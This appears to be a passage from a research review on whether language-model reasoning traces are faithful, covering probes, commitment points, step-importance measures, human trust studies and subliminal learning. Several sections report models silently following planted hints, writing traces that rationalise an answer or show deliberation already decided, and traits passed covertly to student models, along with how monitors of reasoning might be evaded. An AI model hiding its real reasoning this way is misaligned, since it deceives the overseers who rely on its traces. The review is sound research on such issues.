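Some examples look like theater. On a question about what "New World Order" means, the probe predicted R1's answer with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. On a question about Python, by contrast, R1 first favored an answer based on Python 2's rules. It then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

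R1 and GPT-OSS changed course about half as often in traces where they were confident throughout. If they were only acting out their deliberation, they should have changed course just as often in these traces as in the others. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. The marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

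Boppana and colleagues' figures show that such changes were only about twice as common in responses with large shifts in internal belief as in other responses, although they write in their abstract that the changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts. The changes also didn't reliably occur at the same time as the shifts. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps after a shift as in other stretches of text. On GPQA-Diamond, there was no such pattern, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they counted.

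A model might also have good reason to continue after it becomes confident. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The text after that point was mostly unnecessary for the answer, but not completely useless.

### Where the answer becomes fixed

Even when a model needs its trace, it may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where three open models with 14 to 26 billion parameters settle on an answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They left out questions the model could answer correctly without a trace, and those where the trace raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

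The commitment boundary is defined as the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most. Every trace has such a sentence, so finding one doesn't show that anything important happened. But on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In most traces, a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one.

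The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Gemma-4-26B usually reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. This text often contains doubts and checks. In the coat problem, the boundary might fall at "120 / 0.8 = 150". The final check would then be epiphenomenal, but a reader could still use it to verify the price.

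To test the boundary, the researchers changed numbers by up to five in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its original answer in 61% of cases. When they kept the whole trace and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases. Changing half the numbers lowered these rates to 27% and 72%, respectively.

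This comparison isn't quite fair, because changes before the boundary could alter the answer itself if the text already stated it, while changes after the boundary left an intact derivation for the model to use. The 72% also means that heavy changes to the supposedly epiphenomenal text altered more than a quarter of the answers. The later text can therefore affect the answer, though it may be redundant while it agrees with the derivation. Scalena and colleagues add that it could have uses that forced answers can't reveal, such as helping with a follow-up question.

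Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b sometimes became confident of another answer and then dropped it, as happened with 144 in the coat trace. In a typical pair of attempts at the same MATH-500 problem, 71% of the provisional answers found in either attempt appeared in both. This could mean that the problem leads solvers through certain stages, or only that this model tends to approach a problem the same way each time. Comparing provisional answers across models would help distinguish these explanations.

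### Circuits and written steps

A probe can detect an answer in a network but can't show how the network computed it. Circuit studies try to follow the computation through individual components. Jia and Mu (2026) write in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that the circuit tracing of Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) can distinguish faithful computation from rationalization. But this method takes so much work that it remains limited to individual examples.

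An earlier study by Dutta and colleagues (2024) examined the steps a Llama 2 model wrote while solving small logic problems about which categories things belong to. As Jia and Mu describe it, the model both followed the step-by-step procedure and solved the problem by a shortcut, and the two pathways converged in later layers. For example, a model might write that Tom is a cat, cats are mammals and mammals are animals, while another part of the network connects "cat" directly with "animal". The written steps would then describe only one of the two routes the model used to reach the answer.

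*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) surveys other work of this kind. Some of it shows that the model uses the text in its computation. In one counting task, a component of the network looked up "Step 4" in the trace to produce "Step 5". Other studies found internal procedures that would be hard to guess from an answer. A small transformer trained to find paths through a tree worked backward from the goal, climbing one level of the tree in each layer of the network. A reader could follow a path written from the start to the goal without being able to tell that the model had worked backward.

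These studies mostly concern small or older models and simple tasks. They show that a model's text can differ from its computation in several ways, but not how often this happens in the long traces of current reasoning models.

### When the model needs the text

The best argument for trusting traces is that a model can't hide a computation it has to write down. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this with hints that a model had to decode. For example, a hint might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. The remainder when 23 + 3 is divided by 4 is 2, so the answer is option C. A model that can't work this out in a single forward pass has to do some of it in the trace, where a monitor can see it.

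They tested only Gemini models, which often followed simple hints with no mention of them in the trace. With complex hints, the models gave the planted answer little more often than they would have without any hint, and when they did follow one, the trace often contained the computation. Dhoot and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their eleven models. Unacknowledged influence on GPT-5.5 fell from 38 percentage points with simple hints to 5 with complex ones. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its traces almost always showed the computation.

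Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that a model may ignore a complex hint either because it can't decode the hint or because it is less inclined to follow one when it has to reason openly. The standard of disclosure also differed. For simple hints, a language model checked whether the trace referred to the supplied answer or relied on it, but for complex hints it checked only whether the trace contained the computation. A model could therefore decode the hint in its trace, give an unrelated argument for option C, and still be counted as open about the hint's influence.

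They then tested directly whether each model needed a trace, by comparing how often it could decode a hint with and without one. In one kind of puzzle, the model had to multiply two numbers of three to five digits and find the remainder after dividing by 4. Only the last two digits of each number affect the answer, so this is easier than it looks. Writing a trace raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Whether a model needs to write a trace therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

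Across five kinds of puzzle, however, Dhoot and colleagues found no correlation between how much a model needed its trace and how often it disclosed the hint. No model silently followed any kind of hint more than 30% of the time, even when it could have decoded the hint without writing. This is good news for monitoring today's models, but the argument from necessity doesn't explain it. The researchers suspect that the models learned to disclose hints in training, in which case different training could remove this behavior.

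A necessary trace can still be incomplete. In Bürger and colleagues' medical study, the necessary traces almost never mentioned the influence of the patient's sex.

### Explanations that predict behavior

Mayne and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Most of the questions were based on real records. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a version of the question with at most two details changed. It predicted this once with the explanation and once without.

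Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. In the study, the gain ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Most of the explanations were written for users, but the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead.

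Any sensible explanation might help with such predictions, regardless of its source. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average gains for the three best models in each family.

| Models being predicted | Their own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
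| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were consistently more useful than those from other model families, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other families provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of the useful content was not specific to the model that wrote it. That content may have been general knowledge, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease, or reasons that models from different developers share.

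For between 5% and 15% of questions, depending on which model wrote the explanations, they led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The average gain from explanations was only 6% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes.

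### Does difficulty explain the differences?

Several of these results fit the idea that traces are performative on easy problems and real reasoning on hard ones. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. It often made almost no difference on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU, where Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text. If written reasoning doesn't improve a model's answers, the answers probably don't depend much on it.

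Jia and Mu tested the same idea by inserting a false step into a correct trace, deleting everything after it, and letting the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic, 22.3% on MMLU, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The false steps on school arithmetic were changed numbers and operations, while those on the other two benchmarks were misleading statements. When they also changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, the error rate rose to 64.5%.

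They attribute nearly all of the variation to difficulty. But on the same multistep arithmetic, misleading statements caused errors in at most about 24% of cases, so the kind of false step also makes a large difference. The one reasoning model they tested, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was less likely to follow false steps overall, and difficulty affected it less.

How difficult a problem is also depends on the model. In Boppana and colleagues' experiment, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had near-chance accuracy on MMLU at the start of the trace and improved sharply only in the second half. The smaller model apparently had to work out answers that R1 had from the start. Lanham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that only models at a certain level of ability on a task produce faithful traces for it. They found that answers depended more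 on the trace as models grew to 13 billion parameters, and less as models grew beyond that. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) notes that this finding came from a single family of models and questions whether it holds for others.

The difficulty of the question can't explain why traces omit hints, however. Dhoot and colleagues took their questions from GPQA, which also supplied Boppana and colleagues' hard questions. R1's text and internal predictions improved together on those questions, yet many models used an answer planted in the metadata of similar ones without mentioning it. A simple hint makes a hard question easy because the model can copy the answer. Whether the text follows the computation depends on how much computation the model's actual route to the answer requires, and a reader who sees only a hard question and a long derivation can't be sure which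 route the model took.

Scalena and colleagues found that how long models kept writing after settling on an answer depended more on the model family than on the task. Difficulty helps predict whether a model settles on an answer before the trace begins, but it is a poor guide to what the trace leaves out or how much of it is redundant.

### Useful steps in unfaithful traces

R1 didn't need to review the options on many MMLU questions, but its review might contain facts a smaller model couldn't recall unaided. This is a guess, because none of these experiments gave performative traces to a weaker model. It would be fairly easy to test, because Boppana and colleagues have already identified the traces in which R1 was confident throughout.

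The commitment boundary is also specific to one model. A receiver given gpt-oss-20b's trace up to the boundary might still have low confidence in the answer and need the checks that follow. If receivers from several families all reached high confidence in the correct answer at the same sentence, that sentence would be a strong candidate for a shared milestone, provided it didn't simply state the answer.

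The hinted traces from OLMo 3 show that omissions and false steps have different effects on other solvers. The trace that ended by deferring to the metadata gave the wrong answer, but a reader could still use the calculation before that point. A trace that changes the meaning of a question to justify a planted answer is worse, because a solver who follows it will repeat the mistake. If the hint is right, as in the coat problem with 150 in the metadata, other solvers can check and reuse the steps without knowing what prompted them, but a monitor looking for the metadata's influence would miss it.

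## Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

While working on a competition geometry problem, a language model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Later it wrote, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Du and colleagues restarted the model before and after each step to see how often it reached its original answer, which was correct. The first step made no difference. The second uncovered a sign error in one point's position and raised the chance of reaching the answer from about 52% to about 94%.

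Du and colleagues think a reader can't tell from the text alone which of the two steps mattered more. This is a little unfair, because the second step is more specific, and a reader who checked point A could have found the error. But their larger experiment suggests that other language models, at least, usually can't pick out the steps that changed a model's chance of success.

### Measuring which steps mattered

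The experiment used 180 mathematics problems, 30 from each of six sets that range from school arithmetic to AIME. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote ten responses to every problem. With "thinking mode" on, these models write a long trace before they answer. With it off, they write a shorter worked solution. Most of the results come from the shorter solutions, because long traces have hundreds of steps, which makes them impractical to analyze. A step is any piece of text between blank lines.

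At each step, a program generated 50 continuations and calculated the proportion that ended in the model's original answer. The change in this proportion from one step to the next estimates the step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of that answer. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 or below -0.1.

Fifty continuations at each point are too few to detect such a change one step at a time, which would take about 392. Du and colleagues therefore assumed that the chance of reaching the answer stays constant for a while and then jumps, and they used an algorithm to search for these jumps, known as changepoints. If the chance stays constant for 25 steps, the algorithm can estimate it from 1,250 continuations.

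A jump counted only if it was at least 95% likely to exceed 0.1 and the algorithm could attribute it to a single step. Of 17,310 jumps, 7,563 met both conditions, and their median size was about 0.31. Du and colleagues checked the method by splitting the continuations in half. Of the steps they selected using one half, 97% to 99% passed again using the other. When they tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% passed again.

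The method is better at avoiding false alarms than at finding every important step. In simulations, it found only about half of the jumps of 0.15. When the chance of an answer rose evenly over five steps, it attributed the change to a single step in 81% of simulations. Du and colleagues estimate that up to 13% of real responses contain such gradual changes, and the share is highest for long traces.

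About 2% of the steps in the smallest model's worked solutions were consequential. With thinking mode on, the figure was about 0.5%, or one or two steps in a trace of 300. Solutions to easy problems often had no consequential steps, whereas solutions to AIME problems nearly always had at least one. Expressions of doubt and checks were the steps most likely to be consequential in correct solutions, while in incorrect ones it was stating the final answer, which suggests that the model often produced a wrong answer at the end without building up to it.

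The other steps may still have been useful despite these low percentages. In 24% of the smallest model's responses, the chance of a correct answer was clearly above one half at every step, and thinking mode raised this share to 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking mode leaves more problems "effectively solved before the response begins". But a high chance at the start means only that the model will probably succeed if it writes a response. It might still need nearly everything it writes, as in the Boolean example, where a necessary step has no advantage because the model would take it anyway.

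### What other models could recover from the text

Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, to judge which steps were consequential. Each judge read the question, the correct answer, the complete response and one step from it, and rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The researchers also trained the same four models on measured values and tested the resulting "critics" on responses they had not seen.

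The score for this test is the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a reader ranks 1,000 steps by importance, and 20 of them are consequential. At any point in the list, precision is the share of steps so far that are consequential, and recall is the share of the 20 that have appeared. The score averages precision as recall rises from zero to one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02, the share of consequential steps in the whole set.

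No reader could be expected to score 1, because the labels depend on a random sample of continuations. Du and colleagues estimated a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half.

The best untrained judge, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065, about one-ninth of the ceiling. The trained critics did much better on incorrect responses, but not on correct ones.

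| | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' precision-recall score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' precision for their top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Noise ceiling for that precision | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

Part of the gap between the columns may arise because the statement of the final answer is often consequential in incorrect responses, so a critic can score well simply by flagging it. When Du and colleagues repeated the test with advantage measured towards the correct answer, critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance. So the table doesn't show that mistakes are generally easier to find than insights.

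The smallest judge was the same model that wrote the responses, and it ranked its own steps no better than chance. If the text contained information that only the model that wrote it could use, we might expect that model to do better. After training, it scored about as well as the 27-billion-parameter critic. Having written the text may have helped it slightly and made up for its smaller size, or the text may contain little information about advantage for any reader to find. Testing critics from another model family would help distinguish these explanations.

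A step's advantage depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which a reader can't see from the trace. A reader might correctly pick out "120 is 80% of it" as the key to the coat problem, but writing that step makes little difference to a model that reaches the same insight whatever it writes first. The judges' low scores are therefore good evidence against treating a trace as a record of what changed the model's chances of solving the problem, but weaker evidence against shared milestones. A more direct test of shared milestones would measure each step's advantage for several receivers and ask judges to predict the average.

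The results also come from small models of one family, working mostly on mathematics with thinking mode off. In a smaller test with thinking mode on, the critics scored between 0.037 and 0.066 on AIME problems. That is well above chance for such rare steps, but far below the ceiling of about 0.3.

### When a cue settles the answer

Du and colleagues also used advantage to look more closely at a hint test. They chose 100 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every case, the community clearly thought the writer had. Qwen3-1.7B judged each post twice with thinking mode on, first as written and then with an added sentence saying that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong. The model sided with the writer in 37 cases without this cue and 95 with it.

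The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The same pattern appeared in the 37 cases where the model's answer already matched the writer's opinion, so it wasn't just a result of the changed answers. The model probably settled on an answer as soon as it processed the cue, since adopting someone's opinion takes no reasoning.

The responses gave little sign of this. They were almost as long with the cue (16.4 steps on average) as without it (18.9). In one example, the model considered both sides at length, then cited the expert and gave the matching answer. The chance of that answer had been close to 1 from the start, so even the sentence that mentioned the expert had almost no advantage, although an ordinary hint test would count it as an honest acknowledgement. Earlier in the same trace, the model wrongly expanded the forum's abbreviation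 "NTA" ("not the asshole") as "Never Too Agile", which also made no measurable difference.

### Measures of importance that disagree

There is also no single correct list of important steps. Bogdan and colleagues' resampling method favored plans and expressions of doubt, but calculations mattered most when they forced the model to answer after every sentence.

In one of their problems, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. If the model were forced to answer after each step, its answer would probably change when it wrote the multiplication. Resampling would assign the multiplication little importance, because the model would nearly always do it after adopting the rule.

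Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analyzed one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Besides resampling, they studied attention heads, the components through which a transformer draws information from earlier text. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mainly plans, doubts and checks. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences in resampling. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how later sentences changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the effects found by resampling.

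They consider these correlations substantial, given that the measures are noisy and capture partly different kinds of influence. But a reader who learned to find the important sentences by one measure would often be wrong by another.

Du and colleagues' results agree with *Thought Anchors* about expressions of doubt but not about calculations. Du and colleagues found that both were often consequential in correct responses with thinking mode on, doubts more often on AIME and calculations more often on school arithmetic. The two studies used different models and problems and divided the text differently, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason they disagree.

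Du and colleagues also derive a formula that explains some of the disagreement. The value of a state averages over everything the model might write next, including the step in question. A counterfactual measure compares the step only with the alternatives. If the model writes step *a* with probability *p*, then

advantage over the alternatives = A(*s*, *a*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that after "120 is 80% of it", a model writes "120 / 0.8" 90% of the time. It succeeds in 96% of continuations after that step and 46% after any other. The value before the step is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.91, so the step's ordinary advantage is only 0.05, too small to count as consequential. Dividing by the 10% chance of taking another step gives its advantage over the alternatives, 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.50. Both figures are correct, but the first compares the step with the average over all possible next steps, including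 itself, while the second compares it only with the others. Du and colleagues didn't test the second measure on real traces, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

An idea can also matter without depending on any one sentence. *Thought Branches* describes how a model tends to restore an idea after researchers remove it. Such an idea could be essential to the answer even if each sentence that states it has little advantage.

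### Scoring a step by letting another model finish

Developers want to identify useful steps so that training can reward good steps as well as correct answers. Process reward models make this possible by scoring each step of a solution. People can label the steps by hand, but this is slow. Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2024) instead produces the labels automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from each step.

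As Du and colleagues point out, Wang and colleagues' score is mathematically equivalent to advantage, but one model writes the start of the solution and another finishes it. The method therefore assumes that a prefix has the same value for both models, and so, in effect, that steps are shared milestones.

The transfer experiments give this assumption partial support. Roytburg and colleagues found that the same providers wrote the most useful traces for very different receivers. But that result is an average over many traces, and the score for a single step could still be wrong. In the invented coat example, "Wait, percentages" raised the provider's chance of success by 24 percentage points and left the receiver's unchanged. If the receiver finished the solutions, the step would score zero, and training would miss a step that had helped the provider.

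Such a score might still be useful for producing traces that others can follow, since it rewards steps that help a second model. Setlur and colleagues used a second model this way and found that the choice of model made a large difference.

Wang and colleagues also used only eight continuations per step. When the true success rate is near one half, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 0.18, so a single score can't reliably distinguish a helpful step from a harmless one. Training on many examples can average out some of this noise, but not a consistent difference between the two models.

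Other process reward models judge whether a step is correct, which is different from judging whether it mattered. A step can be correct and make no difference, so the poor results Du and colleagues got from their judges don't show that models can't check a proof. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, process reward models have received less attention since DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with rewards based on final answers.

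### Traces that people find hard to follow

Du and colleagues tested only language models as readers. Studies with people have mostly measured how understandable a trace seems to readers, or whether it helps them judge an answer.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four kinds of text for questions about events that overlap in time: the raw trace from DeepSeek-R1, a summary of that trace written by GPT-4o-mini, an explanation of the answer also written by GPT-4o-mini, and a short, correct trace that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

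The study recruited 100 people online, 25 for each kind of text. Each person saw five questions with answers and rated the text from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the ratings. The paper calls them medians, but values such as 3.46 are more likely to be means.

| | R1 trace | Summary | Explanation | Program's trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
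| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

But when the researchers trained four small models on these texts, R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three, and the program's traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. Kambhampati and colleagues see this as a strong separation between what helps models and what helps people.

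The separation is real in this experiment, but its cause is unclear. GPT-4o-mini had to keep each summary under 100 words, while R1's traces were often long and repetitive. Length alone could explain much of the tiredness and frustration, and longer texts might also give a model more to learn from. People found R1's traces hard work but not incomprehensible, since they still rated them above the middle of the scale on the questions about understanding.

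Lack of education probably doesn't explain the low ratings. In four similar studies in Bhambri and colleagues' *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, roughly half of the participants had an undergraduate degree, and most of the rest had a higher one. The pattern also fits Pal and colleagues' study, where people rated one model's traces as less clear than another's, although both were about equally useful to other models.

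### Do traces help people spot wrong answers?

When a wrong answer comes with a trace, the reader has a chance to find the step where the reasoning failed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people benefit from this. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow the subjects but usually couldn't solve the problems.

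Each of the five groups had 25 people. Everyone saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against the answer. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
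|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| R1's trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted wrong answers equally often whether they saw the trace or the answer alone, but they accepted more right answers with the trace. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and this share was lower with the trace (41.9%) than without it (47.3%). The table therefore doesn't support their claim, which Kambhampati and colleagues repeat, that traces significantly increased false trust.

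A better reading is that traces made people more willing to accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones. Readers who could find the faulty steps should have accepted fewer wrong answers. The arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about seven points, but with roughly 100 judgments behind each percentage, that difference could easily be chance. The rise of almost 15 points in acceptance of right answers is about twice its standard error, and the real uncertainty is larger than the standard error suggests because each person judged several answers.

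Any benefit from the trace was limited to people who didn't already know the answer. Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of the answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% without it. For those who thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 61.7% and 47.4%. Those who said they knew the answer did worse with the trace, judging 63.6% correctly, compared with 80% without it.

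The participants' opinions of the traces are better evidence of misplaced trust. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted it 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. Finding a trace helpful may have persuaded people to accept the answer, or people who already believed the answer may have been more inclined to call the trace helpful.

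*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar link from a study in which people saw reasoning that contained deliberate errors. Their trust in the model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more also noticed fewer of the errors.

Participants in Palod and colleagues' study were also poor judges of where an explanation came from. In 56.5% of cases, they said R1's own trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same of the one-sided argument in 83% of cases, although a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written it after R1 answered.

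## Do traces carry content that only their author or its relatives can use?

People in Palod and colleagues' experiment often misidentified which model had written an explanation. A computer program can usually identify which model wrote a trace, even though traces from different models share much of their form. But the content of a trace with a recognizable style can still be usable by other models. To find content that only the author or its close relatives can use, researchers have to test what other models get from the text.

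### Seven moves that traces share

*ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) looked for recurring moves in 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models in six families. The models were working on problems from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning.

The researchers took the first three words of every sentence and kept those openings that contained only common words and occurred in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks. This left 5,464 openings, such as "wait let me". A small language model converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm grouped the openings with similar numbers. The researchers tried between six and eleven groups and chose seven because those groups agreed best with labels that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave to passages from the traces.

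| Move | Typical openings | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" | Start a new piece of work |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Return to the given facts |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | State a condition the solution must meet |
| Hypothesizing | "so perhaps", "for example if" | Try out a possibility |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Raise a complication |
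| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Signal a possible mistake |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "yes" | Draw a conclusion |

In the coat problem, "Wait, let me test that" would count as backtracking.

To check that the groups made sense, Lee and colleagues gave three language models the name and description of each group, along with 12 typical openings. The models then sorted 350 new passages into the seven groups. They were right 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for random guesses. This test is easier than it looks, because a passage's opening alone determines its group, so the models could match that opening against the typical ones. One of the three models had also helped choose the number of groups.

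All 12 models used all seven moves, but the groups are so broad that almost any long piece of problem-solving in English would contain openings from all seven. Running the same analysis on solutions written by people would help show whether the moves are distinctive of reasoning models.

Two models can make the same move without reaching the same milestone. For example, both might write "wait", but only one might then find an error. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 85% of 1,294 backtracking passages from responses to graduate-level science questions as rechecks of a single calculation or claim, and only 1.6% as a change of strategy.

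The moves are somewhat related to success. A program given only the order of the moves, without the words, scored a correct trace above an incorrect one for the same problem about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the traces for each problem came from different models, so the program could have beaten chance by recognizing the stronger models' habits, without learning anything about good reasoning.

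### Who wrote this trace?

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a trace. It used 8,000 measurements of the phrases in the text and 117 measurements that mostly covered how often the moves occurred and in what order. It was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

The classifier also had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.987. Given a random trace from one model and a random trace from any of the others, it rates the first as more typical of that model 98.7% of the time. In their conference abstract, Lee and colleagues attribute this score to the moves alone, but their full paper describes a classifier that also used the phrases. It is therefore unclear how much of the score comes from the structure of the reasoning and how much from favorite expressions.

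The classifier often confused two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen. It attributed 41% of the Llama model's traces to the Qwen model, and 29% of the Qwen model's traces to the Llama model. The base networks come from different developers, Meta and Alibaba, but both distilled models learned to reason from R1's traces. So a model can acquire much of another's style by training on its text, even if the two started from different networks.

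Lee and colleagues treat the thinking text they received from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as raw traces, but Anthropic's documentation describes such text as a summary. So for these two models, the classifier may have learned to recognize the style of the summaries.

A classifier could identify which model wrote a trace even if any solver could use every step, as long as each model phrased the steps in its own way. It would do equally well if the traces contained private codes, so a high score isn't evidence for either view.

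### Predicting one model from another's reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested whether one model's reasoning helps a reader predict another model's answers. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These are chat models, not reasoning models, but they can write a step-by-step rationale when asked.

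Each model answered a question about a short Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted how the model would answer a different question about the same passage, once with the model's rationale for the first question and once without it. There were 1,204 pairs, and some of the questions had no answer in the passage.

Llama's rationales raised GPT-5-mini's share of exactly correct predictions by 24.0 percentage points when it predicted Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models' answers. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the useful information is about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

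The 5.8-point difference probably overstates how much of the benefit is model-specific, because the two figures also involve predicting different models. Even with their own rationales, the gains were only 22.3 points for Qwen and 18.4 for Mistral, an average of 20.3. For these two models, Llama's rationales were therefore about two points less useful than their own and provided about 90% of the benefit. Explanations from other families provided a similar share in Mayne and colleagues' study.

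The shared part may consist of facts about the passage, which would help predict any careful reader's answer. In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The rationale included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. This fact also nearly gives away the answer.

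The remaining part may reflect a model's habits, such as how readily it declines to answer. But GPT-5-mini could use this information even though it isn't related to any of the three models, so the experiment measures what an outsider can read about a particular model, rather than what only that model can read. The experiment also doesn't test whether the rationale helps anyone solve a problem, because GPT-5-mini had to predict wrong answers as well as right ones.

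The size of the effect also depends on which model reads the rationales. The gain from Llama's rationales for its own answers was 24.0 points with GPT-5-mini as the reader and 17.9 points with DeepSeek-R1.

### How a hidden trait passes to a related model

The best evidence for content that mainly affects a model's relatives comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. A "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output can acquire a trait of the teacher, even when the text seems unrelated to that trait.

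van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design. Researchers first give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls or by training it to behave badly. The teacher then produces unrelated material, which can be number sequences, computer code or reasoning traces. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait, and the student trains on the rest. A second student trains on similar material from a model without the trait, as a control.

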